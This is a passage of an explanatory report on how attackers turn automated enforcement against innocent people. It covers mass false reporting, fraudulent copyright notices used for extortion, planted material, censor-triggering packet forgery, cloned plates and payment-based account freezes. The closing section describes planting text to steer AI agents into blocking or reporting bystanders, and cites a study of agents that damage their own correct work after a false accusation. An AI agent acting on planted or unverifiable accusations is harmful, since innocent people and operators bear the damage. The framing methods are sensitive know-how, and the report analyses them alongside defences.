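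All these descriptions of what the networks attempted come from Meta, which ran the reporting system. They omit how many targets lost an account and how long the wrongful bans lasted. Meta benefits from showing that it catches such networks, but wouldn't benefit from publishing how often they succeed.

Facebook's help pages have told users that the number of reports doesn't determine whether something comes down. Volume can still help an attacker if each complaint gets a fresh look. Suppose that a reviewer wrongly upholds a complaint against a harmless post with probability q, and that n complaints lead to n independent reviews. The chance of at least one wrongful removal is

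1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each complaint is reviewed independently and has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 200 complaints and more than 99% with 1,000. The platform can prevent this by reviewing the post once and applying that decision to all later complaints about it. Attackers can still get some new reviews by complaining about other posts or alleging other violations, which may be why the Indonesian and Bangladeshi groups made so many different accusations.

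Some people sell bans as a service. In 2023 Craig Silverman and Bianca Fortis of ProPublica profiled someone known as OBN, who boasted of getting Instagram accounts banned through false reports, then charging the owners to restore them. Someone who sells bans has reason to exaggerate, but the reporters also interviewed people who had lost their accounts.

### False copyright notices

A copyright notice is stronger than an ordinary report because the law gives the platform a reason to act on it. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law of 1998, a platform avoids liability for a user's infringing file if it removes the file promptly after a proper notice. It must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. The user can send a counter-notice, and the platform then restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant sues. A shop that receives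 a false notice in the week before Christmas can therefore follow the procedure correctly, win and still lose the season. (Penalties for false notices exist, and they come up with the other counter-measures.)

In a lawsuit filed in California in November 2023, Google alleged that two men in Vietnam and unnamed associates had opened at least 65 Google accounts and used them to send thousands of false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. They allegedly sent some of the notices in the names of well-known companies. Google said the men seemed to be connected to websites selling printed T-shirts and wanted to remove competing sellers from its search results.

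Google publicly announced that more than 100,000 businesses' websites were affected. In its complaint, however, it counted web addresses, and one online shop can have thousands of those, so the number of businesses affected may have been much smaller. Google's claims are also one party's allegations, but a company is unlikely to invent an admission that its own removal process worked for the attackers.

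In the Bungie case, the attacker impersonated a copyright holder. Bungie makes the video game *Destiny 2*, and many players post videos about it on YouTube. In March 2022 some of them received copyright strikes in Bungie's name, and so did Bungie's own channels. The company sued and alleged that a player had sent 96 false notices from Gmail accounts resembling those of its copyright agent. Bungie had previously gotten some of his uploads removed, and it described the notices as retaliation. If that is right, he got other players punished partly to turn them against Bungie, which had to convince its fans that it hadn't sent the notices.

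Other false notices are used for extortion. YouTube closes a channel that collects three copyright strikes within 90 days, so a creator with two strikes is easy to threaten. In one of the best-documented cases of steering, YouTube sued a Nebraska man in 2019 over notices against people who made videos about the game *Minecraft*. One of them had received two strikes and then a demand for $150 through PayPal or $75 in bitcoin. The man settled for $25,000 and admitted to sending dozens of false notices.

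The same scheme reached Instagram in 2026. Bradbury (2026), in *Copyright scammers get Instagram accounts suspended and demand payment*, reported that scammers file fraudulent complaints and then offer to withdraw them for money. According to The News International's *Instagram creators hit by new fake copyright strike scam* (2026), they exploit an automated system that penalises repeated strikes, and their demands start at $50. One victim with more than 1.5 million followers paid $50 to get his account back. Loupia (2026), in *De faux signalements de droits d’auteur permettent de rançonner des comptes Instagram*, reported that several others said they had lost much of their income before they gave in. At $50, a creator who earns more than that in a day loses less by paying than by waiting a day or more for an appeal.

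YouTube's figures show how hard this kind of abuse is to measure. Most copyright claims on the site come from Content ID, a program that compares uploads with files supplied by approved rights holders. In the first half of 2021, it made about 722 million claims. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million of them, or 0.5%, and won 60% of those disputes, or about 2.2 million.

Very few of these claims can have been malicious. When Content ID finds a match, no person has chosen the video, so the claimant may not have intended to harm the uploader. The claimant may own the music while the uploader has a licence to use it, or the use may fall under an exception for criticism or parody. An uploader also wins by default if the claimant doesn't answer within 30 days, even if the claim was sound. An undisputed claim isn't necessarily valid either, because creators may fear that fighting it will bring a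 formal takedown and a strike.

Anyone can request a removal through YouTube's public web form. In the same report, YouTube said that more than 8% of the videos named in those requests were the subject of claims it considered abusive. The rate was 0.2% or lower in the tools it offers only to selected rights holders. YouTube calls a request abusive only when it has evidence beyond a lost dispute, such as a false identity or a claim to something the sender plainly doesn't own. It will miss the more careful impostors, so the real rate may be higher.

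### Banned material in the victim's account

The attacks described so far rely on a false accusation. Someone who breaks into another person's account can instead create a real violation, by posting material that breaks the rules so seriously that the platform closes the account at once. The software correctly detects the violation, but the platform blames the account's owner instead of the intruder.

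In 2026, Athenia Rodney, who has run JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost the group's accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had seized the accounts, according to a New York Times investigation relayed in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026). Rodney sent in identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened.

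There may be many more such cases. When the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked for comments on account bans, it received more than 750 that met its terms. Many came from people who said Meta had banned them for child exploitation content they had never posted. According to the Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), others said that strangers had broken into their accounts and used them before the ban. The Board did not investigate these complaints, and a person who did post such material would say the same thing.

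An intruder can also get a victim's account closed without posting under the victim's name, by linking another account to it. Meta lets people connect their Facebook and Instagram profiles, and it sometimes closes all of a user's accounts at once, as it did in the case before the Board. Users have described finding a stranger's Instagram account linked to their Facebook profile, then losing both because of something posted on Instagram.

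The intruders' motives are rarely known. Some may have used a stranger's account to distribute illegal pictures while evading enforcement themselves. Others may have wanted to lock the owner out for good, or to ruin a particular person. An intruder was steering enforcement only if they meant the ban to fall on the owner, and neither Rodney's case nor the comments to the Board establish that intent.

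### Praise that looks bought

Online marketplaces punish sellers who buy favourable reviews, which gives rivals a reason to buy such reviews for them. *Prime and Punishment*, Josh Dzieza's 2018 article for The Verge, describes an example. Zac Plansky sold rifle scopes on Amazon and usually got about one review a day. One morning he found 16 new five-star reviews, many apparently copied from reviews of a different scope. He reported them to Amazon, which removed most of them within days. Two weeks later Amazon suspended him for manipulating reviews, froze his funds and took down his listings. It took him weeks to get his shop back.

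Amazon usually can't see who paid for a review, although it can see who benefits from it. The clumsiness of the 16 copied reviews suggests a saboteur, as it did with the click bots, but a guilty seller could be clumsy on purpose. Plansky's own report to Amazon doesn't prove his innocence either, because a guilty seller could, as a precaution, report reviews he had bought himself.

Dzieza presents the reviews as a rival's work, but the story comes mainly from Plansky. Amazon's published figures don't show how common such cases are. The company said it blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023, but that total combines reviews that sellers bought for themselves with hostile reviews of competitors and any fake praise meant to get a competitor suspended.

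In 2020 a federal grand jury in Seattle indicted six people for bribing Amazon employees and contractors. According to the indictment, the insiders restored suspended sellers who paid them, suspended those sellers' competitors and helped flood the competitors' listings with false negative reviews. Several defendants later pleaded guilty. The insiders used Amazon's controls to suspend sellers themselves, rather than triggering its automated enforcement from outside. Still, the case establishes that some sellers will pay to have a competitor shut down, which is hard to prove from a burst of strange reviews.

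### What changed in 2026

Meta is now replacing much of its human content review with AI. In March, it announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). It said that in early tests the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. By June, AI was doing half of the company's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta wanted AI to do more than 90% of the review for certain formats by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026).

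In November, several Meta employees anonymously told the Guardian that the company's moderation AI often misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removes posts that break no rule. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays their account of "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff. One employee tried to raise a problem with a moderation team and found that the team no longer existed. Another said the software can make mistakes on a greater scale than people because it works faster, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026).

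Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both sides could be right, because a system with a lower error rate can still make more mistakes in total if it makes more decisions. If people made 100 mistakes, the AI would make 87 in the same number of decisions and 174 in twice as many. Meta has not published the tests and describes the result as an average. An average over ordinary posts is weak evidence of how the systems handle posts that somebody has designed to cause a mistake.

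According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people posted in a quarter. Meta calls this measure "enforcement precision", but precision usually means the share of removals that were correct. Because Meta divides by all posts, and the vast majority of posts are never in question, even a very unreliable system could score well. "Less than 0.1%" also allows for up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts.

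Users who are wrongly banned may struggle to reach a person. Meta said in March that people would keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. That month Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal and has nearly a million followers, learned that Meta had marked her accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. Constantin calls that appeal automated and reports that more than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking for human review. Meta answered that its older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times had asked about. If so, those cases are not evidence against the new AI, but they still show how little an appeal could do.

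Recorded takedowns are also rising. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 incidents of account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The group's own counts don't separate AI errors from human decisions or steering. Meta said that most of the Brazilian cases followed valid court orders or electoral rules.

In June 2026, the Oversight Board agreed with Meta's ban on an Instagram account that had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face, but it was much more critical of how Meta bans accounts in general. Meta can permanently ban an account either because its strikes over a year pass a threshold or because Meta decides that a single violation is bad enough. Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts. Its main intermediate penalty there is to stop the user from broadcasting live, which only accounts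 with more than 1,000 followers can do anyway.

The rules are also hard to follow. Meta says on one page that a 30-day restriction on posting may come after five strikes, and on another that it may come after ten. The Board called for written reasons in appeals, human review of borderline cases and a notice to users when automation contributed to a penalty. But it made no formal recommendations because this was a pilot case, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*.

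An attacker can use both routes, although the Board wasn't writing about people who turn enforcement on others. A series of smaller accusations can trigger the strike system, as in the copyright scam, while an intruder can trigger the single-violation rule by posting one sufficiently serious picture. A temporary suspension would limit the damage in both cases and give the owner time to prove what happened, but it would also let some dangerous users return.

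### Does judging the post make steering harder?

An AI that examines the post should be harder to sway with a thousand false complaints. Human reviewers vary in judgement and tiredness, so each new complaint gives the attacker another chance at a wrongful removal. A model tends to give the same answer to the same post. If it always does, a thousand complaints are no more likely than one to get a harmless post removed. But an attacker who finds a harmless post that the model misclassifies can expect the same mistake again.

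If an intruder plants illegal pictures by posting them from Rodney's account, even a perfect image classifier will correctly find a violation. In the terms used for AdSense, better AI improves the score f(x) but doesn't by itself improve the attribution of x to a person. As false reports become less effective, a determined attacker therefore has more reason to break into the victim's account or trick the victim into posting something.

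AI might also improve attribution. Meta says that one of its new systems stopped an account takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which looked harmless by itself. Such a system could check before a ban whether the owner was in control of the account when the banned picture appeared. Meta reported in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% in a year. Then in May 2026 hackers used its AI support chatbot to attack Instagram accounts. The published totals are more than 20,000 accounts (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram hack impacted more than 20,000 users*) and 34,000 (Constantin). The hackers could have used any of those accounts to plant banned material, though there is no report that they did.

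Legal notices are even harder for AI to judge, because the post often doesn't contain the information needed to decide. A model can recognise a song in a video, but it can't determine from the video whether the uploader has a licence or whether the person complaining owns the song. The Instagram extortion scheme appeared six months after Meta announced its new systems. Fake reviews are difficult in the same way as legal notices, since a model may correctly conclude that somebody paid for them and still not know who.

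No public data show whether attackers have moved from false reports to planting. Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* of August 2022 (Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues, 2022) lists a section on mass reporting networks in its contents. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers five kinds of threat, and mass reporting isn't one of them. Attackers may have given it up, or Meta may have chosen to cover other subjects. The later report mentions about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan and probably kept for later use. Meta discusses them under fraud, but accounts like these could also file complaints.

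Ignoring all user reports would also harm people. The journalist in the Oversight Board's case had to complain to people she knew at Meta before the company acted on the threats against her. Someone without such contacts depends on the report button, and a platform that discounts reports because some are malicious will also miss more honest ones.

### Accidents without an attacker

Wrongful bans also happen when nobody is trying to cause them. In October 2026 Instagram took down the account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for over an hour.

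*Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (Torff, 2026) reported that an AI tool, Anthropic's Claude, had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags in sudden bursts, which Meta's security software misclassified as automated abuse. Instagram's engineers traced the suspension to this activity, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026). The content of the movement's posts played no part in the suspension, so judging posts more accurately would not have prevented the mistake.

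A larger accident happened in 2026 at Discord, a chat service with more than 200 million monthly users. Its software, which compares uploaded pictures with known harmful material, began to flag harmless ones, including chessboards, spreadsheets and the grids in which *Minecraft* players keep their items. Discord intended flagged accounts to lose only the ability to upload while a person checked the picture, but a bug caused the software to ban them instead. The bans stayed in place even after reviewers cleared the pictures.

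The bug affected about 8,200 accounts from May onwards and another 200 over one weekend in July, according to Discord's statement in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026). Discord said it had restored them all, although Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) mentions a note from other users disputing this.

Nobody is known to have exploited the bug, but for a time an attacker could have used it easily. Once users had worked out that grids were risky, someone could have asked a rival to post a chess position. The rival would have uploaded the trigger willingly, seeing nothing wrong with it.

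Discord took about two months to find and fix the bug, even though thousands of people lost their accounts and many of those who complained described the same kinds of picture. If an attacker had used the bug against one person, there would have been no matching complaints to support that person's appeal, and it would have looked like any other claim of innocence.

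## How have network filters, traffic cameras and payment checks been turned on bystanders?

The Discord users were banned for chessboards they had uploaded themselves. Other enforcement systems act on a computer's address, a number plate or an incoming payment. These systems can penalize people who have done nothing, because someone else can forge the address, copy the plate or send the money.

### Getting a national censor to block somebody else

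China, Iran and Kazakhstan filter the internet traffic that crosses their borders. When the filtering equipment detects a forbidden word or website name, it interrupts the connection. It often keeps blocking traffic between the same two computers for a minute or more, even if their later messages are harmless. Researchers call this residual censorship.

In 2021 Bock, Bharadwaj and colleagues showed in *Your Censor is My Censor* that an outsider can use censorship equipment to cut two computers off from each other. Every internet packet carries a source address, which the sender fills in, like the return address on an envelope. An attacker can put the victim's address on a packet with forbidden content and send it across the border to a server that the victim uses. The equipment attributes the content to the victim and blocks the victim's next messages to that server. This is identity forgery,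 and it requires no flaw in the victim's computer or the server.

The forgery can work even over TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic at the time. Two computers using TCP exchange opening messages before they send any data. The server's opening message goes to the address on the packet, so a forger never receives it and can't answer it properly. But censorship equipment often receives only half of this exchange, because traffic leaving a country can take a different route from traffic coming in. If the equipment waited for a complete exchange, it would miss a lot of forbidden content. All the residual censorship that Bock and colleagues studied could start without a complete exchange.

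The researchers attacked only their own machines. They tried to cut off servers in Iran, Kazakhstan and Beijing from 17 "victim" computers in places from Sydney to Dublin, and repeated each attack 20 times. Every attempt in Iran succeeded. In Kazakhstan, forged packets that imitated encrypted web traffic always worked, while those that imitated unencrypted traffic always worked against half of the victims and never against the other half. In China the success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the victim, the server and the kind of traffic.

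Routing probably caused the failures. A forged packet from the attacking machine in Seattle may enter Kazakhstan through different equipment than a genuine packet from Dublin. In that case, the equipment that received the forgery never handles the genuine traffic.

To keep a block in place, the attacker has to renew it before it expires. That takes a bandwidth of

s × k / T

where s is the size of the trigger in bits, T is how long a block lasts, and k is the number of separate blocks the attacker has to maintain. For unencrypted web traffic in China, one block covers everything the victim sends to a given service on the server, so k is 1. The attacker then needs only about 13 bits per second, as Bock and colleagues point out in their own summary of the work. In Iran and Kazakhstan a block covers a single connection, which the equipment identifies partly by a number that the victim's computer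 picks. An attacker who can't predict this number has to cover all 65,535 possibilities. That takes about 422,000 bits per second in Iran and 634,000 in Kazakhstan, which an ordinary home connection can carry.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the attack works. In China, a single trigger blocked only about half of the later requests, and the rate kept rising until about the seventh trigger, though sending even seven takes less than 100 bits per second. For Iran and Kazakhstan, the researchers told the attacking machine which number the victim would use. The perfect scores therefore show that the forgery works there, but nobody ran the attack at full scale.

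A victim who keeps trying to connect can prolong the block. In Iran and Kazakhstan, any further packet from the victim restarts the block's timer, and computers automatically resend packets that get no answer. Bock and colleagues advise victims to stop and wait a few minutes, or to connect through a proxy so that their traffic carries a different address. An attacker who learns of the proxy can attack that too.

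Many networks discard outgoing packets with a false source address, so the attacker has to find one that doesn't. The attacker must also generally be on the same side of the border as the victim, with traffic routed through the same equipment, and generally can't confirm that the block has taken effect.

Bock and colleagues recommend that censors abandon residual censorship, or at least show users a page explaining the block. Failing that, the equipment could drop only packets that match the exact point the offending connection had reached. Requiring a complete handshake would stop forged traffic from triggering a block, but they doubt that a national system could do this when a connection's traffic is split across different routes. They reported the weakness to several national response teams and received no reply.

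They knew of no real attack of this kind, though they thought one would be extremely hard to detect. They did know of one case in which someone had induced a censor to block third parties. VPN Gate is a network of volunteer-run relays for getting round censorship. Its developers noticed that China's filter, the Great Firewall, was copying their published list of relays and blocking every address on it without checking, so they began to mix innocent addresses into the list. For two days they could choose which addresses China blocked, until the firewall's operators added a check. This was poisoning, since VPN Gate corrupted the firewall's blocklist and didn't imitate anyone's traffic, and it was much easier to stop because the operators could test whether an address really belonged to a relay.

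### Newer filters in China and Russia

In April 2024 the Great Firewall began filtering QUIC, a newer protocol that now carries a large share of web traffic. After a single packet naming a forbidden website, the firewall blocks the sender's traffic to that service for three minutes, without waiting for the server to answer. In 2025 Zohaib, Zao and colleagues reported in *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China* that this filtering made the attack possible again.

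Researchers rented victim machines in 32 of Amazon's cloud regions. Each machine tried to send a packet to a server in Guangzhou every five seconds for half an hour, while a machine in the United States sent packets forged to look as if they came from the victim. Seventeen of the victims lost nearly all contact with the server. Only 10 of the 360 packets sent from Paris arrived, for example. Another seven victims lost roughly half of their packets, and eight, mostly around the Pacific, lost none.

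Zohaib and colleagues warn that an attacker could also cut China off from foreign DNS servers, which translate website names into addresses, and cause widespread outages there. Telling the operator about the flaw was a harder decision than usual, because a repair might produce a better censor. The team still warned the Chinese authorities in January 2025 to protect users, and recommended that they remove the QUIC filter altogether.

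Nobody replied to the warning, although the private web page describing the attack received 37 visits in a month. On 13 March 2025, QUIC traffic from outside China stopped triggering the block. The warning may have prompted the change, but the firewall had already stopped reacting to incoming traffic at most of the team's Chinese test sites in September 2024, though not in Beijing or Guangzhou. The repair is partial, because an attacker inside China, on a network that permits false addresses, can still block other people's traffic to servers abroad.

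Russia's filter now has similar features. Heitmann, Niere and colleagues (2026) measured it in March and April 2026 in *On Russia’s Early Introduction of QUIC SNI Censorship*. A block lasts seven minutes, further packets restart the timer, and only traffic leaving the country can trigger a block. They didn't test whether a third party could forge the trigger. The long block and restarting timer would help an attacker, but the attacker would have to work from inside Russia.

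### Shooting back at the wrong computer

A counter-attack is more serious than a block that lasts a few minutes. In August 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked US National Security Agency documents, told *Wired* about an agency programme called MonsterMind. According to the passage quoted in Reason's *New Snowden Profile in Wired Reveals New NSA Secrets Like 'MonsterMind'*, its software would watch for traffic patterns that indicated a foreign attack, block the attack at the border, and then "automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

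Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through computers in innocent third countries and can disguise where it came from. He said somebody in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital".

Software only has to recognise a malicious packet to block it (the score f(x), in the terms used for AdSense), and discarding the packet does no harm to the person whose address it carries. To counter-attack, the software also has to identify the sender correctly (the attribution to a party i).

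Defensive software that blocks an address after one bad packet has the same problem. An attacker can send crude attacks with the forged address of a company's customer, and the company's firewall may then block the customer. The attacker doesn't need to manipulate training data, as was done to mislead the worm filters. Careful administrators therefore list addresses that the firewall may never block automatically.

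Forged addresses are also easier to deal with than hijacked computers. An attacker who needs to receive replies can't use a forged address, but can break into the hospital's computer and attack from there. The traffic then really does come from the hospital, so checking the address won't reveal that someone else is responsible.

Snowden's account is the main public source on MonsterMind. *Wired* described the programme as "in the works", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*. No public record shows that the NSA ever switched it on, and no automatic counter-attack is known to have hit a framed bystander.

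However, the kind of evidence such a system would use has misled human analysts. In February 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The attackers had planted traces of malware associated with North Korea, and some analysts at first suspected that country. About a month later, Kaspersky showed that one of the traces was forged, and in 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers. The investigators had time to change their minds, which an automatic response would not have allowed.

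Later debate over "active" cyber defence has largely been about who may authorise it. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2017 would have let companies enter the computers of people who had hacked them. Critics objected that companies would attack the wrong computers, and the bill never passed. In May 2025, Japan adopted a law that allows its police and armed forces to disable servers used in an attack, normally after an independent commission approves. This allows time for a second look, but the commission relies on much the same technical evidence as those asking for permission.

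### Cloned number plates

A traffic camera photographs a number plate, and the authority sends the fine to the vehicle's registered keeper. Drivers must by law display the plate, so anyone can copy it from a parked car. In the United Kingdom, 11,394 motorists reported cloned plates to the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency in 2025, up from 10,463 in 2024 and 7,377 in 2020, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Number plate cloning spikes by nine per cent* (2026).

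These totals are only a rough guide to the number of clones. In The Sentinel's *Car cloning of plates 'is on the rise'* (2025), a transport minister says the reports come from people who received letters, fines or penalties about a vehicle they "do not recognise or accept responsibility for". According to GB News' *Drivers at risk of penalties and police charges*, the DVLA says some reports probably result from clerical errors, such as a council typing in the wrong registration.

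Other victims may never contact the DVLA because they deal only with whoever fined them. The Daily Mail's *The number plate cloning crimewave you can't avoid* (2026) cites a BBC investigation that found authorities cancelled 22,450 fines because of cloning in 2021 and almost 37,000 three years later, a 64% rise. One cloned plate can collect many fines, so the number of fines can't be compared directly with the number of motorists.

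A keeper who receives such a fine has to show that the photographed car is not theirs. National Numbers' *Everything You Need to Know About Number Plate Cloning*, a guide from a plate seller, advises reporting the clone to the police and then returning each fine with the crime reference number, an explanation and any evidence, such as security-camera footage, location data or witness statements. The keeper should also tell the DVLA, which may issue a new registration number. If a council rejects the explanation, the keeper can appeal to an independent tribunal. For a speeding offence, the police ask the keeper to name the driver, and ignoring that letter is a separate offence, even if the keeper's car was not the one photographed.

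The camera's photograph may show that the car is a clone if it has different wheels or lacks a dent. But if somebody copies the plate of a matching car, the keeper has few differences to point to. A Daily Mail article describes a stolen car that carried the plates of the writer's Volkswagen Golf and served as its "evil twin". If different cameras recorded the same plate in Leeds and London ten minutes apart, comparing the sightings would prove that a clone existed, but not which car was the clone.

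Few cases lead to an investigation. The public made 7,837 reports in 2022, and GB News puts the number of investigations that year at 101, or about one for every 78 reports. In September 2026 the government announced money for a new roads policing team, according to BVRLA's *Crackdown on illegal number plates* (2026). The team will test equipment that detects plates altered so that cameras can't read them. This should help against drivers who hide from cameras, but not against good clones, which cameras can read.

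Most plate cloning isn't steering, because the driver of the second car wants to avoid fines or disguise a stolen vehicle, and any similar car's plate would do. The keeper of the original car is harmed incidentally, as a household is when a neighbour shares films over its Wi-Fi. In the one well-known report of deliberate framing, a local newspaper in Montgomery County, Maryland, said in December 2008 that high-school students were printing copies of other people's plates on photographic paper, fixing them to their own cars and speeding past cameras to take revenge on teachers and classmates. The prank needed only a printer and a car, but its scale is uncertain because the newspaper relied on a parent's account.

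### Money that arrives with a taint

Banks and cryptocurrency services look for money connected with crime, and many treat contact with it as a reason to act. But they generally let anyone pay into an account without the owner's consent.

Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum network, mixed people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on it, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder money. The next day an unknown person began using the service to send payments of 0.1 ether, each then worth less than $200, to the public addresses of well-known people, including the television host Jimmy Fallon and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Nobody can refuse a payment on Ethereum, so each had technically received funds from a sanctioned source. Users called this "dusting".

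Within days, people found they could no longer use some cryptocurrency services' websites. The entrepreneur Justin Sun said Aave, a lending service, had blocked his account after somebody sent him 0.1 ether from Tornado Cash. Aave attributed the blocks to data from TRM Labs, a company that rates the risk of cryptocurrency addresses, and said it had dealt with the problem. The blocks applied to Aave's website, so people who knew how to reach the underlying lending programs directly could still use them.

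The sender chose the recipients and clearly meant to link them to a sanctioned service. Many people saw this as a protest intended to make the sanctions look absurd. If so, Aave's blocks may have been an unintended side effect. In September the Treasury said that its rules technically applied to dusting, but that it would not prioritise enforcement against recipients who were late in reporting such payments and had no other link to sanctions. This reassured recipients more about the government than about private companies, which still had their own reasons to be cautious. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, after a court ruled that it had exceeded its powers.

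In South Korea, people use the same kind of trigger for extortion. A 2011 law requires banks to suspend an account at once when somebody reports having sent money to it because of telephone fraud, known locally as "voice phishing". The Asia Business Daily's *Unknown Money in Your Account?* describes how an attacker pays money into someone else's account and then falsely reports the payment as the result of fraud. The bank freezes the account and stops all remote transactions in the owner's name. The attacker may then demand payment to withdraw the report, or may leave the account frozen as revenge.

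On a Friday night, a stranger sent one man a million won (several hundred dollars). Over the next three days, the sender made a series of one-won transfers and used the attached messages to threaten to go to the police on Monday unless the man got in touch. People who receive such deposits can be charged with embezzlement if they spend the money, and contacting the sender may invite further threats, so the official advice is to return the money through the bank.

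In another version, the report to the bank is honest. A fraudster who is already deceiving one person gets them to send small sums to a third party's account. When that person later reports the fraud, the bank correctly finds stolen money in the account and freezes it. The fraudster then offers to have the freeze lifted for a fee. The financial regulator warned of this in 2023, according to the Asia Business Daily's *New Voice Phishing Scams on the Rise*. The scheme is especially harmful to a shopkeeper who urgently needs cash, because paying the fraudster may not end the freeze and the person who made the report is hard to reach.

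Freezes of this kind can also hit bystanders when nobody intends them. The Asia Business Daily's *I Could Also Become an Accomplice in Voice Phishing* describes a woman who applied for a part-time job in 2020 and found six million won in her account. The supposed employer called it a mistake and asked her to send it to another account. She refused because the names didn't match, and asked her bank to stop the payment. The next day the person who had lost the money reported the fraud, and the bank froze her account. It later told her she would be barred from financial transactions for ten years. The fraudster had wanted to launder money through her and gained nothing from the freeze.

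The national figures mix all these cases, and no published count separates out the owners who were set up. South Korean banks suspended 27,652 accounts in 2023 and 32,409 in 2024. Lee (2026), in *KB Kookmin Bank, Shinhan Bank and Peers See Fraud-Linked Account Freezes*, reports that the five largest banks froze 72,128 accounts in the first five months of 2026, more than double the 32,683 in the same months of 2025. The two sets of figures probably use different definitions. People in the industry attribute the latest rise to investment scams and other new frauds, and most of the frozen accounts may well have belonged to criminals.

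The best-known freezes elsewhere also look like side effects. In September 2025 Thai shopkeepers complained that banks had frozen their accounts because customers' payments had passed through accounts used by fraudsters, and some shops began to insist on cash. In January 2025 the Delhi High Court considered the case of a pharmaceutical company that had lost access to its account over a disputed 200 rupees. These victims may not have been targeted, since criminals also make ordinary purchases. Taiwan's police, by contrast, have a procedure specifically for malicious small transfers. After the press reported that one person's account had been frozen following 25 such transfers, the Criminal Investigation Bureau said that these victims could clear their names by submitting evidence, without waiting for prosecutors to drop the case, according to PR Times' *Warning Account Status Can Be Lifted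 Without Non-Prosecution Order* (2026).

South Korea has gone further and tried to make the attack less rewarding. A 2023 proposal to amend the law let account owners object to a freeze and have it limited to the suspect sum. The Asia Business Daily's *Account Frozen by Voice Phishing?* reports that in May 2026 the regulator gave banks five business days to decide. Banks previously had no deadline, and some freezes lasted months. Requests for further documents can still extend the review to 13 business days.

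Small deposits also get a simpler review, after which the bank must release everything except the disputed amount. An attacker who deposits 10,000 won can freeze an account holding 10 million, a thousand times what he put in, but after the review only his 10,000 won stays frozen.

However, the simpler review is only for accounts that have no earlier suspensions and whose other transactions are clearly living expenses. Someone whose account was suspended because of an earlier attack may therefore not qualify if it happens again. Shopkeepers, who are among those a freeze hurts most, may not qualify at all, because their accounts are full of payments from strangers.

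### Nothing to refuse

A person can guard a social media account with a better password, but comparable precautions hardly exist here. The forged packet never passes through the victim's computer. A driver can't lawfully cover a number plate, and the holder of a bank account or an Ethereum address has no button for declining a deposit. Each system treats a fact about an identifier as though it were something the owner had done. (None of these triggers is an attributable fault, a standard whose price comes up with the other counter-measures.)

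The victims differ in what they can do afterwards. A car's registered keeper may have a photograph that shows the wrong car. A Korean account holder can often name the sender, because the attacker had to use a bank account and file a report, although that name may belong to another victim. Someone cut off by a national filter sees only that the server doesn't respond, and may reasonably blame a slow connection.

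## Can an AI agent be led to block or report an innocent party?

A traffic camera or a bank's freezing rule reacts to one narrow kind of event. Some operators now give similar work to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools. An agent can read emails, logs and web pages, then send messages, change settings or remove users. It may react to any text that seems to describe serious wrongdoing, so an attacker can try to steer it by planting a convincing story about the victim where the agent will find it.

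In the notation used for AdSense, x is now everything the agent reads, and f(x) is the model's interpretation of it. Nobody has written down the threshold t, which depends on the model's training and instructions. Attribution is also weak. A memo recording that Smith approved a fraudulent payment may be the agent's only evidence that Smith was involved. A human investigator could call Smith, ask the bank or wait a week, but an agent can often only open other files on the same system, which the attacker may also have planted.

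*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that can't check an accusation. An agent has done a piece of work correctly but receives a message falsely blaming that work for a fault elsewhere. The records that would disprove this are on a system the agent can't reach. The agent should leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence, but the paper describes agents that damage the correct work instead. In these tests the agent itself is accused, though it would know just as little if someone else were.

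### Tests with invented crimes

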